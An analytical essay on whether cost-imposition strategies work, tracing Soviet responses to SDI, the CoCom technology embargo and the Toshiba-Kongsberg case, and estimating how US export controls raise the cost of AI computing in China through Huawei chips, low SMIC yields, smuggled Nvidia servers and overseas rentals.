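Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to develop defences to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The programme, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", included research on lasers and other weapons in space. A widely held view is that Soviet leaders saw they could not match it and gave up the wider contest. Ekman leans towards this view, writing that the Soviets "appear to have acquiesced" and that the programme seems to have prompted Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, to admit that his country could no longer compete.

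Until fairly recently, the debate over whether cost imposition worked drew on little evidence from Moscow. Writers on the Strategic Defense Initiative relied almost wholly on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents.

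Podvig found that the Soviet Union did respond, and that its response at first looked huge. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes of research on missile defence and space weapons. Their stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995, with no commitment to deploy anything. But the defence industry had filled them largely with projects it already had. Engineers had been working on the Skif space laser since 1976, and the government had first approved the new missile defence system for Moscow in 1978. One of the two programmes included almost every Soviet satellite and launcher then under development, as well as the Mir space station. Podvig argues that the industry was using SDI to secure money for its own plans, and that the most expensive projects needed no extra resources when they were reclassified under the new programmes.

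The attempt to match SDI faded quickly. A Soviet commission had concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In May 1987 a test version of Skif failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By then Gorbachev wanted an arms control agreement and saw such tests as an obstacle, and by September the work had stopped.

The Soviet government turned to countermeasures instead. In July 1987 it considered plans to shorten the time that missiles burned their engines, spin the missiles so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, add more decoys, and attack American satellites. Engineers also studied fitting one large missile with eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Most of these ideas relied on proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. The Soviet Union did not adopt the missile countermeasures,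 because they were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that confidence in the countermeasures helped Soviet leaders stop insisting on limits to SDI and proceed with reducing their arsenal.

The direct cost was therefore small. Podvig thinks it unlikely that the response measurably strained the Soviet economy, and he found no evidence that SDI added substantially to the military burden. The cost-exchange ratio must have been poor for the United States. The response also left Russia with weapons that the United States had no reason to want it to have. Engineers flight-tested a gliding warhead from one of the countermeasure projects in 1990 and again in 2004, the second time as part of Russia's response to a newer American missile defence.

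Kataev's papers are better evidence about programmes and budgets than about morale. A Soviet leader might have concluded from SDI that the country was falling hopelessly behind, even if his engineers had a cheap answer to it, and Podvig accepts that the programme seriously worried Soviet leaders. But he notes that shifting money from military to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Even if SDI did frighten Moscow into concessions, it did so without making the Soviet Union spend much, so its success would not show that cost imposition worked.

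Planners in the Pentagon's competitive strategies programme saw that a rival might negotiate its way out of a costly arms race. By 1988, according to Andre, they were studying how the Soviet Union might use arms control to delay or eliminate the American weapons they hoped it would struggle to match.

### What the spending estimates show

Estimates of total Soviet military spending offer a rough check on all these cases together. If American programmes had forced the Soviet Union to spend much more, its total should have risen faster, but for most of the period it rose more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* describes a joint estimate that the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency sent Congress in 1986, and the paper's *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* describes their 1989 report on 1988.

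| What the agencies estimated | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All military spending, decade before 1974 | 4% |
| All military spending, 1974–85 | 2% |
| Weapons purchases, 1975–81 | About 1% |
| Weapons purchases, next three years | 1% (CIA) or 3–4% (DIA) |
| All military spending, 1988 | About 3%, similar to the previous several years |

The slowdown began in 1974, and Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought the foreign threat was manageable and their purchases were sufficient. If they did, the United States was not successfully provoking them. Even from 1981 to 1985, when American weapons purchases grew by 13% a year, the Soviet response was at most modest. The CIA and DIA disagreed about those years partly because the DIA counted only 350 major weapons systems, while the CIA tried to count everything.

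The estimates leave some room for a late response, since growth in Soviet military spending seems to have risen from about 2% to about 3% a year in the second half of the 1980s. If American pressure caused all of that extra percentage point for four years, Soviet military spending would have ended up about 4% higher than otherwise. The agencies thought the military took 15% to 17% of national output in the early 1980s, so the extra spending would have come to less than 1% of output, which is a real cost but not enough to have ruined the country.

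These figures cannot rule out diversion. If the Soviet budget was more or less fixed, as Marshall assumed, pressure from American bombers would have led to fewer tanks rather than higher total spending. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which looked at the decade after 1967, spending on forces along the Chinese border grew more than twice as fast as total spending and made up a little over a tenth of it. The long-range nuclear forces limited by the SALT II arms agreement also made up a little over a tenth, but spending on them grew more slowly than the total. Much of the diversion in those years came from the Soviet Union's quarrel with China rather than from American weapons.

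Military spending weighed on the Soviet economy. Its share of output had risen from 12–14% in the early 1970s because economic growth was slowing even faster than growth in the military budget. CIA analysts calculated that weapons purchases took more than a quarter of all machinery production, though they made up no more than 7% of output. Each extra missile arguably harmed the economy far more than its price suggested, because it used up scarce machinery and electronics that civilian factories badly needed. This is a good argument that Soviet military spending did harm, but it does not show that American policy caused the spending.

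The CIA's estimates have been badly wrong before. In the mid-1970s, the agency raised its figure for the military's share of Soviet output from well under 10% to between 11% and 13%. Critics later attacked its estimates of the whole economy. Trachtenberg, in *Soviet Economic Performance*, quotes a columnist who wrote in 1994 that the agency had thought the economy three times its real size. If that were true and the spending estimates were right, the military would have taken nearly half of Soviet output, which is hard to believe. A more modest overestimate of the economy would still mean that the military burden was heavier than the CIA reported. These criticisms don't much change the timing of the military growth, because they were mostly about the size of the economy. To hide a large response to the United States, the estimates of military growth would have to be wrong in a particular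 direction at a particular time.

Some scholars explain the Soviet retreat without giving any one American programme a main role. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* sets out the argument of William Wohlforth and his co-authors that Gorbachev's policy was mainly an adjustment to economic decline. They held that the economy did well enough until the mid-1970s, then suddenly got worse. The downturn came a decade before Weinberger adopted competitive strategies and coincided with a slowdown in Soviet military growth. Ekman concludes that American strategy probably added hardships that contributed "in some way" to the collapse. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the strategy worked.

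### Successes picked in hindsight

Most of the famous cases come from people looking back for examples. Ekman complains that histories of cost imposition tend to include only successes, count the costs incompletely, and leave doubt about whether anyone intended the result. Defence secretaries do not publicise failures in their annual reports to Congress, and failed attempts are hard to recognise later. If the United States built a weapon and the Soviet Union ignored it, historians could count it as a failure only if they knew that American officials had hoped for a response. Without a list of attempts, nobody can say how often the strategy works.

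The naval race that followed HMS *Dreadnought* is a useful check because Ekman found an assessment of it that counted both sides' spending. That assessment put British and German spending about equal. The usual evidence for a British success is that other European powers stopped building their existing designs and that Germany had to rebuild the Kiel Canal for larger ships. Britain kept an advantage at sea for at least 20 years, so building the ship may still have been the right decision, but it was not the bargain that the usual story suggests. The bomber case has never had an accounting even this thorough, and its reputation rests on Soviet spending alone.

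It is also doubtful that the Pentagon's programme deserves credit for any of these results. The bombers and the submarine hunt were decades old when Weinberger announced the programme in 1986, and Ekman notes that even Daniel Goure, who praised the way the Pentagon took up the approach, conceded that SDI had no explicit connection with it. Andre found that the programme never produced a decision about the long-term competition, and his account of its end helps explain why. In November 1988 the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, signed a memorandum with restrictions that effectively derailed the programme. People close to the programme believed that the armed services and the Joint Staff had prompted the memorandum. In May 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, issued a report titled *Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies*.

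Andre does offer one piece of evidence on the other side. Between the autumn of 1987 and the winter of 1988, Soviet newspapers and military journals published scores of articles attacking the programme, some of them harshly criticising the defence secretary. Andre took this as a sign that Moscow understood the idea and feared it. He was writing under contract for the office that ran the programme, so his reading of the Soviet press is somewhat less credible, while his finding that the programme decided nothing is more credible. Many of the attacks came from one man, Georgiy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada. The articles may show that the programme alarmed Soviet officials, but they cost almost nothing to publish, so they are not evidence that it imposed significant costs.

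## What did the Cold War technology embargo achieve?

The Soviet Union had to respond to the bombers, submarines and missile defences of the arms race. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also withheld technology from the Soviet bloc, much as Washington now withholds chips from China. This embargo is a closer precedent for the chip controls than the arms race is, and there is better evidence that it delayed the Soviet bloc than that it imposed costs on it.

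### How CoCom worked

The allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc, and a related body, ChinCom, did the same for China. CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno.

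The lists concentrated on "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They covered computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, puts the total at more than 500 items. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for weapons. When relations eased in the 1970s, a period known as détente, there were thousands of exceptions each year. Under one of them, an American company sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Washington also allowed more computer sales from 1974, on condition that Western inspectors living in the Soviet Union could visit the machines and scale them down if they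 were more powerful than the buyer needed.

In 1976 an American panel led by J. Fred Bucy argued that the main danger was the transfer of manufacturing know-how, and Washington began pressing its allies to control know-how as well as finished products. The chip controls cover chipmaking tools for a similar reason.

A National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the American side of the system in 1987, in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. The panel said the controls were meant to prevent or delay improvements in Soviet bloc forces. It proposed to measure their benefits by how far they did so and by how much defence spending they saved the West, but not by how much more they made the Soviet Union spend.

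### How much delay

The British economist Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay it. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave a much longer lead for the mid-1970s and warned that it was shrinking. The National Academies panel, in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, did not think the Soviet Union was catching up at all.

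| Estimate | Field | Lead over the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Department of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 years by 1985 |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years on average, not closing |

A ten-year lead in the mid-1970s could hardly have shrunk to two to five years by 1978, so either the estimates measured different things or some were wrong. The estimates also cover the whole gap, but Mountain said only that the controls contributed to it, and nobody has managed to separate their effect from that of the West's faster innovation.

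Better evidence comes from a lapse in enforcement. Soon after Mountain's estimate, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in putting integrated circuits into weapons, so tighter controls had presumably been slowing it down. Soviet records also support this, showing that collectors met only about a third of the military industries' requests for Western technology each year. But requests were growing by about 15% a year, so part of the shortfall may just reflect rising demand.

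It is less clear whether any of this delayed Soviet weapons. The Academy's panel did not know. The Department of Defense, which had reason to stress the danger, said that Western technology made new Soviet weapons more sophisticated but that they took about as long to field as before.

### A burden or a saving?

Much of the evidence on Soviet spending comes from the Farewell papers, internal documents that a KGB officer with that code name gave to the West in 1981. The officials who wrote them had an interest in exaggerating their success, so the figures warrant some caution.

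The papers describe a programme under the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. It collected single items and documents that weapon designers had asked for. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles a year to buy them, which the Pentagon put at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. A separate effort, which relied heavily on Western middlemen, smuggled or bought production equipment in bulk, including more than 2,500 major pieces for chipmaking between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. One middleman, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms working for him. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers that could help design chips, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

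Soviet engineers copied much of the technology they obtained. Their Ryad computers followed IBM's designs, and one of their microprocessors was a modified Intel 8080A that kept the American part number.

The Soviet military industries credited the commission's programme with saving 1.4 billion roubles of research costs from 1976 to 1980. Its fund would have come to about 2.5 billion over the same period, so by these figures the programme cost more than it saved. That comparison probably understates the programme's value. The commission may not have spent the whole fund, since it met so few requests, and the savings figure covered mostly researchers' time, leaving out capital costs and the value of better weapons. By Soviet estimates, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar alone saved five years of development.

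The strongest evidence that spying raised productivity comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how information from East German informants in the West affected productivity between 1970 and 1989. It finds that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the gain.

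The embargo's cost to the Soviet Union should be measured against the price of buying technology, because buying is what the embargo prevented. Stealing a design can cost less than inventing it but more than buying it. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally. If it spent the commission's whole fund at double the market price, it paid about 250 million roubles a year extra, or $0.7 billion at the Pentagon's conversion rate.

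That is only a rough guide. Bulk smuggling probably cost far more than the commission's purchases, which would raise the figure. But part of the fund went on secret weapons documents that no Western government would have let anyone sell, even without CoCom. The Academy's panel thought espionage was the Soviet Union's most valuable way to get Western technology, and that export controls could not stop it. Soviet agents had been stealing Western industrial secrets since at least 1924, so most of the spying would have happened anyway.

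Copying may also have done more lasting harm than the prices did. The panel thought that reliance on outdated Western equipment might have maintained or even widened the Soviet lag. But Leese traces the reliance on Western computers largely to détente, when the West seemed willing to sell. Soviet planners had ordered a 260% increase in computer production, and after their industry could not deliver it, they turned to foreign suppliers and dropped most independent development. Easier sales may have contributed to that mistake, which the embargo did not cause. People who want to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's chips hope that sales will have a similar effect.

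### What it cost each side

In 1985 the Pentagon sponsored a study that tried to estimate the benefits of the controls in dollars. Analysts started with some 2,000 export applications from 1983 and 1984, mostly refused ones for sales directly to the Soviet bloc. Military and technical experts then picked out 79 that involved important technology the Soviet Union might copy. They estimated that approving those sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. They also estimated that NATO would have had to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion over the same period to counter the resulting weapons.

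The Academy's panel was not persuaded, because the analysts had treated every refusal as a successful denial without checking whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or use it. The panel asked the Pentagon for the data behind the estimates but did not receive them. It also found no support in the study's text for the more widely quoted claim that the Soviet acquisition programme cost the West perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

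For its own report the panel commissioned an estimate of what the controls cost the American economy. The consultant William Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, arrived at $9.3 billion for 1985:

| Cost to the United States in 1985 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc and China | 1.4 |
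| Paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on exports and foreign sales | 0.5 |

Finan associated the lost exports with 188,000 fewer American jobs and thought the loss to national output, including wider effects, might reach $17.1 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the direct cost was lost business with Western countries. American rules were stricter and more complicated than those of other CoCom members and still applied after a product was sold, which gave foreign buyers a reason to choose other suppliers. Finan thought the damage was worst for low- and medium-technology goods, where buyers had many alternatives and the controls did least for security. One American customs officer told the panel that his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

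Dividing the Pentagon's yearly figure by Finan's total gives a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.05 to 0.1, so the United States lost ten to twenty times as much as it cost the Soviet Union. Counting only the lost exports to the Soviet bloc and China raises the ratio to between 0.4 and 0.7. Neither ratio is very reliable. The Pentagon counted only 79 refusals but assumed that all of them worked. Finan left out long-term losses but treated lost sales as if the workers and materials behind them had no other use. Adding lost profits to lost sales also probably counts some money twice.

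Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the report and the panel that wrote it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Yet a former Air Force chief of staff headed the panel and a former defence secretary sat on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel saw a "compelling justification" for export controls but wanted to narrow them. The embargo looks like an expensive way to make the Soviet Union spend money, and if it was worth having, the reason was the delay it caused.

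### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A single breach could undo much of that delay. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to sell a Soviet trade organisation four computer-controlled milling machines that could cut very smooth ship propellers. It sold four smaller ones in 1983, and the eight machines together cost about $28 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied controllers and software. CoCom barred the sale of machine tools that could cut along three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that its nine-axis machines were a simpler model, and Kongsberg labelled its equipment "spare parts". The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they made quieter propellers for Soviet submarines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

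Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. With a range that wide, they were close to guesses, and some of the people discussing the damage had a stake in how large it seemed. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, says that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. French firms had indeed sold such machines, in breach of CoCom's rules, and Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned of those sales.

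Even the lowest damage estimate is more than 35 times what the Soviet Union paid for the machines. The purchase would not have looked important in any tally of Soviet spending, which supports Schelling's objection.

The United States responded by tightening controls on its own machine toolmakers, even though the machines had come from Japan. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, by James Lewis, a former American arms control negotiator, says the tighter controls drove most of these companies out of business. Lewis gives no figures. Finan warned that prices, exchange rates and product quality also affected how American firms fared abroad.

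### A lag with other causes

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because of its own economy, which would mean that much of the gap did not come from the embargo. Soviet agencies obtained a great deal of Western technology, but their factories could not absorb it. Managers had to meet output quotas, and installing a new process put the quota at risk. Civilian and military industries shared little, and firms had few direct links with one another. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, gave a similar explanation in 1983, saying that modern military power depended on computers and that "we cannot make computers widely available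 in our society".

This explanation fits the panel's finding that the Soviet Union was not closing the gap despite its huge collection effort. It is harder to reconcile with the East German results, which show that a planned economy made real gains from stolen technology, though not enough to catch up.

China is a different kind of target from the Soviet bloc because its companies compete in world markets and have turned foreign technology into dominant industries before. Lind and Mastanduno note that China supplies about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries. In chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7-nanometre processors without extreme ultraviolet machines. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on China will leak at least as badly as CoCom's did and that China will make more of what leaks. They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding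 up Chinese innovation. Their evidence for this is mostly individual successes, such as DeepSeek's models, which cannot show what the same companies would have done with unlimited chips. SMIC also made its processors with deep ultraviolet machines that it had been able to import, so they are evidence of a gap in the controls as well as of Chinese skill.

The difference between the two economies does not settle whether controls on China are worthwhile. A smuggled machine that would have sat idle in a Soviet factory may be very productive in a Chinese one, which makes leaks more harmful and strict enforcement more valuable. Mastanduno told the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that the current controls are worth the effort if the control list stays short, though he expects "a modest contribution" at best. The difference does more to weaken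 the case for cost imposition. If Chinese firms can absorb technology well, the money that controls push them to spend is more likely to buy something useful, and the net cost to China is smaller.

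## How do the controls raise the cost of AI computing in China?

A Chinese company that wants to train or run AI models can buy weaker Chinese chips, pay smugglers for Nvidia's, or rent Nvidia's chips in another country. These routes usually cost more than buying from Nvidia would, but the price of a chip is a poor guide to how much more. A cheap chip can be the expensive option if it uses more electricity or spends much of its time waiting for data. A fairer comparison uses the cost of a unit of computation:

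**Cost per unit of computation** = (price of the hardware ÷ years of use + electricity per year + buildings and staff per year) ÷ useful performance

Useful performance is a chip's top speed multiplied by the share of that speed the software uses. Analysts often measure speed in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

The table below applies the formula to Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that US officials by default refuse to license for export to China, and to the Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of Huawei's newest chip. The chip prices and speeds come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch's $20,000 price for the 950DT is a guess, since no authoritative price exists. The other inputs are round-number assumptions: four years of use, 2 kilowatts for each B300 and 1.5 for each 950DT, electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $1,000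 per kilowatt per year for buildings and staff.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Chip cost per year | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Electricity per year | $1,050 | $790 |
| Buildings and staff per year | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Total per year | $13,050 | $7,290 |
| Top speed, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of one H100-equivalent for a year | $5,220 | $14,580 |

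The Huawei chip costs about half as much as the Nvidia chip but does about a fifth of the work, so each unit of computation costs about 2.8 times as much. The table assumes both chips run at top speed, which no chip does in practice. If software limited the Nvidia chip to 40% of its top speed and the Huawei chip to 30%, the Huawei chip's cost per unit would be 3.7 times the Nvidia chip's.

The penalty also depends on the task. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage per dollar at about 3.4 times for arithmetic on very short, 4-bit numbers. But the two may perform equally well per dollar on tasks limited by how fast data reaches the chip, such as writing out a chatbot's answer word by word, because they offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

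### More chips, more wiring, more electricity

Based on the figures above, a company needs five 950DTs to match one B300. Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and the more chips there are, the more time they spend waiting for one another.

Nvidia puts 72 chips in one rack and joins them with copper cable, so any chip can reach any other at full speed. Huawei's current system, the CloudMatrix 384, spreads 384 chips over 16 racks and needs optical links between them. A larger system due at the end of 2026 will join up to 8,192 chips. Huawei cannot connect all of those chips to one another at full speed, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The extra switches and optical parts use power and floor space, and they break down more often than a single rack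 does. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a sense of the electricity involved. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on satellite images and estimated that the site's four AI buildings can supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three of the buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, though the uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

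If Horinger's four buildings are similar in size, the three in use have about 215 megawatts of power, or 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A B300 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent on the assumption used in the table, so Horinger needs roughly three times as much power for the same work. Horinger's chips are a generation older than the 950DT, which may use less power for the same work. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

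### Old lithography and low yield

SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei increasingly relies on, has only deep ultraviolet machines, which cannot print the finest lines in a single pass. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Every extra pass takes up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each one also adds a chance that a pattern will land slightly out of line with the last and ruin the chip.

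Ruined chips lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 chips. At a yield of 80%, 48 chips work and each costs about $208. At 30%, 18 work and each costs about $556.

An extra $350 is small compared with the $20,000 that a finished AI chip might sell for. Low yield does more harm by limiting how many chips a factory can make. A factory with a 30% yield has to process almost three times as many wafers as one with an 80% yield to get the same number of working chips, and it may not have enough machines. SMIC plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central, but part of any new capacity would go to making up for low yield.

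SMIC does not publish its yields on these chips or what its advanced wafers cost to make. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people, that the yield on Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. At 40%, each working chip in the example would cost about $417.

Huawei's designs are indirect evidence that yield is still a problem. The 910C, its best chip of 2025, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC in Taiwan. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two pieces are only about 400 square millimetres each. Defects are scattered roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger piece is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. If 30% of the larger pieces worked, the same rate of defects would give a yield of about 48% on the smaller ones, and Huawei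 would get some 60% more working silicon from each wafer. Smaller pieces leave less room for arithmetic units, so the 950 is probably weaker partly because Huawei had to work around SMIC's yield.

### Scarce memory

The controls have also cut China off from the main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Before the December 2024 rule took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI thinks this is enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT, are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory.

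Huawei has responded by splitting its newest chip into two versions. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and moves 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind and moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data transfer to and from memory. This is a sensible way to conserve scarce high-bandwidth memory, but customers get a less versatile chip.

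Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, made up as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only about a fifth of these chips are the 950DT. Most Chinese buyers of Ascend chips get chips with slower memory or an older design, so the cost comparison at the start of this section uses a chip that few of them have.

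### Smuggled chips

For Nvidia's best chips, the cost of the controls shows up as a price. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, followed the trade in servers that each hold eight B300s. A server leaves the factory at about $550,000 in the United States. Prices in China rose steeply during 2026:

| When | Asking price for one server in China | Multiple of the US factory price |
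|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |
| Early December | $3 million | 5.5 |

The November figure comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), and the December figure comes from a Taiwanese report, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

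These are asking prices, and many of them come from people who have nothing to sell. Caijing described a trader who flew to Shenzhen in August to get closer to the source of the chips. On his third day he heard that the owner of some B300s was staying at a certain hotel, and he found 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting in the lobby and the street. One seller he met would release a single server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for future delivery. After two months he had not closed a deal.

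A buyer who really paid $3 million would struggle to earn it back. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that B300s rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that rate, a server rented out every hour of the year would earn about $500,000, so recovering the price would take six years, before electricity costs. Anyone paying that much must either expect far higher rents in China or have no other way to get the chips.

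American rules don't explain the whole premium. In April, when the United States already barred Blackwell sales to China, a server cost less than twice the factory price. Supply has tightened since. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, linked a jump in prices by June to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Beijing restricts imports of American AI chips too, so smugglers must get past both governments. Demand for computing has also grown everywhere, and the price of renting a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 by the end of October 2026.

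Some of the markup that AI companies pay goes to Chinese middlemen, so it is not all a loss to China. The country as a whole loses the part that goes to foreign intermediaries, along with the time and effort of everyone in the chain.

### Renting abroad

Renting computing abroad was the cheapest way around the controls until November 2026, because a lab could use Nvidia chips at close to the world price. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in South-East Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report, put China's remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total production that year at the equivalent of 880,000. Although the first figure is a stock of chips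 in use and the second is a year's production, the overseas route was clearly as important to Chinese companies as Huawei's factories.

The November rule on renting compute abroad threatens Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute runs an exchange for AI computing, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres with Chinese customers have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans. The price of a B300 on his company's index fell 7% in a month, while rents inside China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November.

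Supply within China is harder to assess. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had come up for sale after the rule. A week later, resellers in Shenzhen said they had none and were steering buyers to older chips. Both reports could be true, since the market has so many middlemen.

### Moving off Nvidia's software

At these prices, an Ascend is cheaper than an Nvidia chip. Owning a B300 bought on the black market for $3 million a server costs about $39,000 a year per H100-equivalent, on the same assumptions as before. Renting one for a year at the late November rate costs about $25,000. The Ascend 950DT costs under $15,000. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so the Ascend must have large drawbacks that the table leaves out, including its scarcity and its software.

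Most AI developers write programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which contains finely tuned routines for the calculations that models need. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. A team that switches has to replace or rewrite routines, track down errors that may lie in its own code or in Huawei's, and then work out why the program runs slowly. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Leaving chips idle during the switch may cost more than the engineers' salaries. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost about $6 million for every month it sat idle.

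DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

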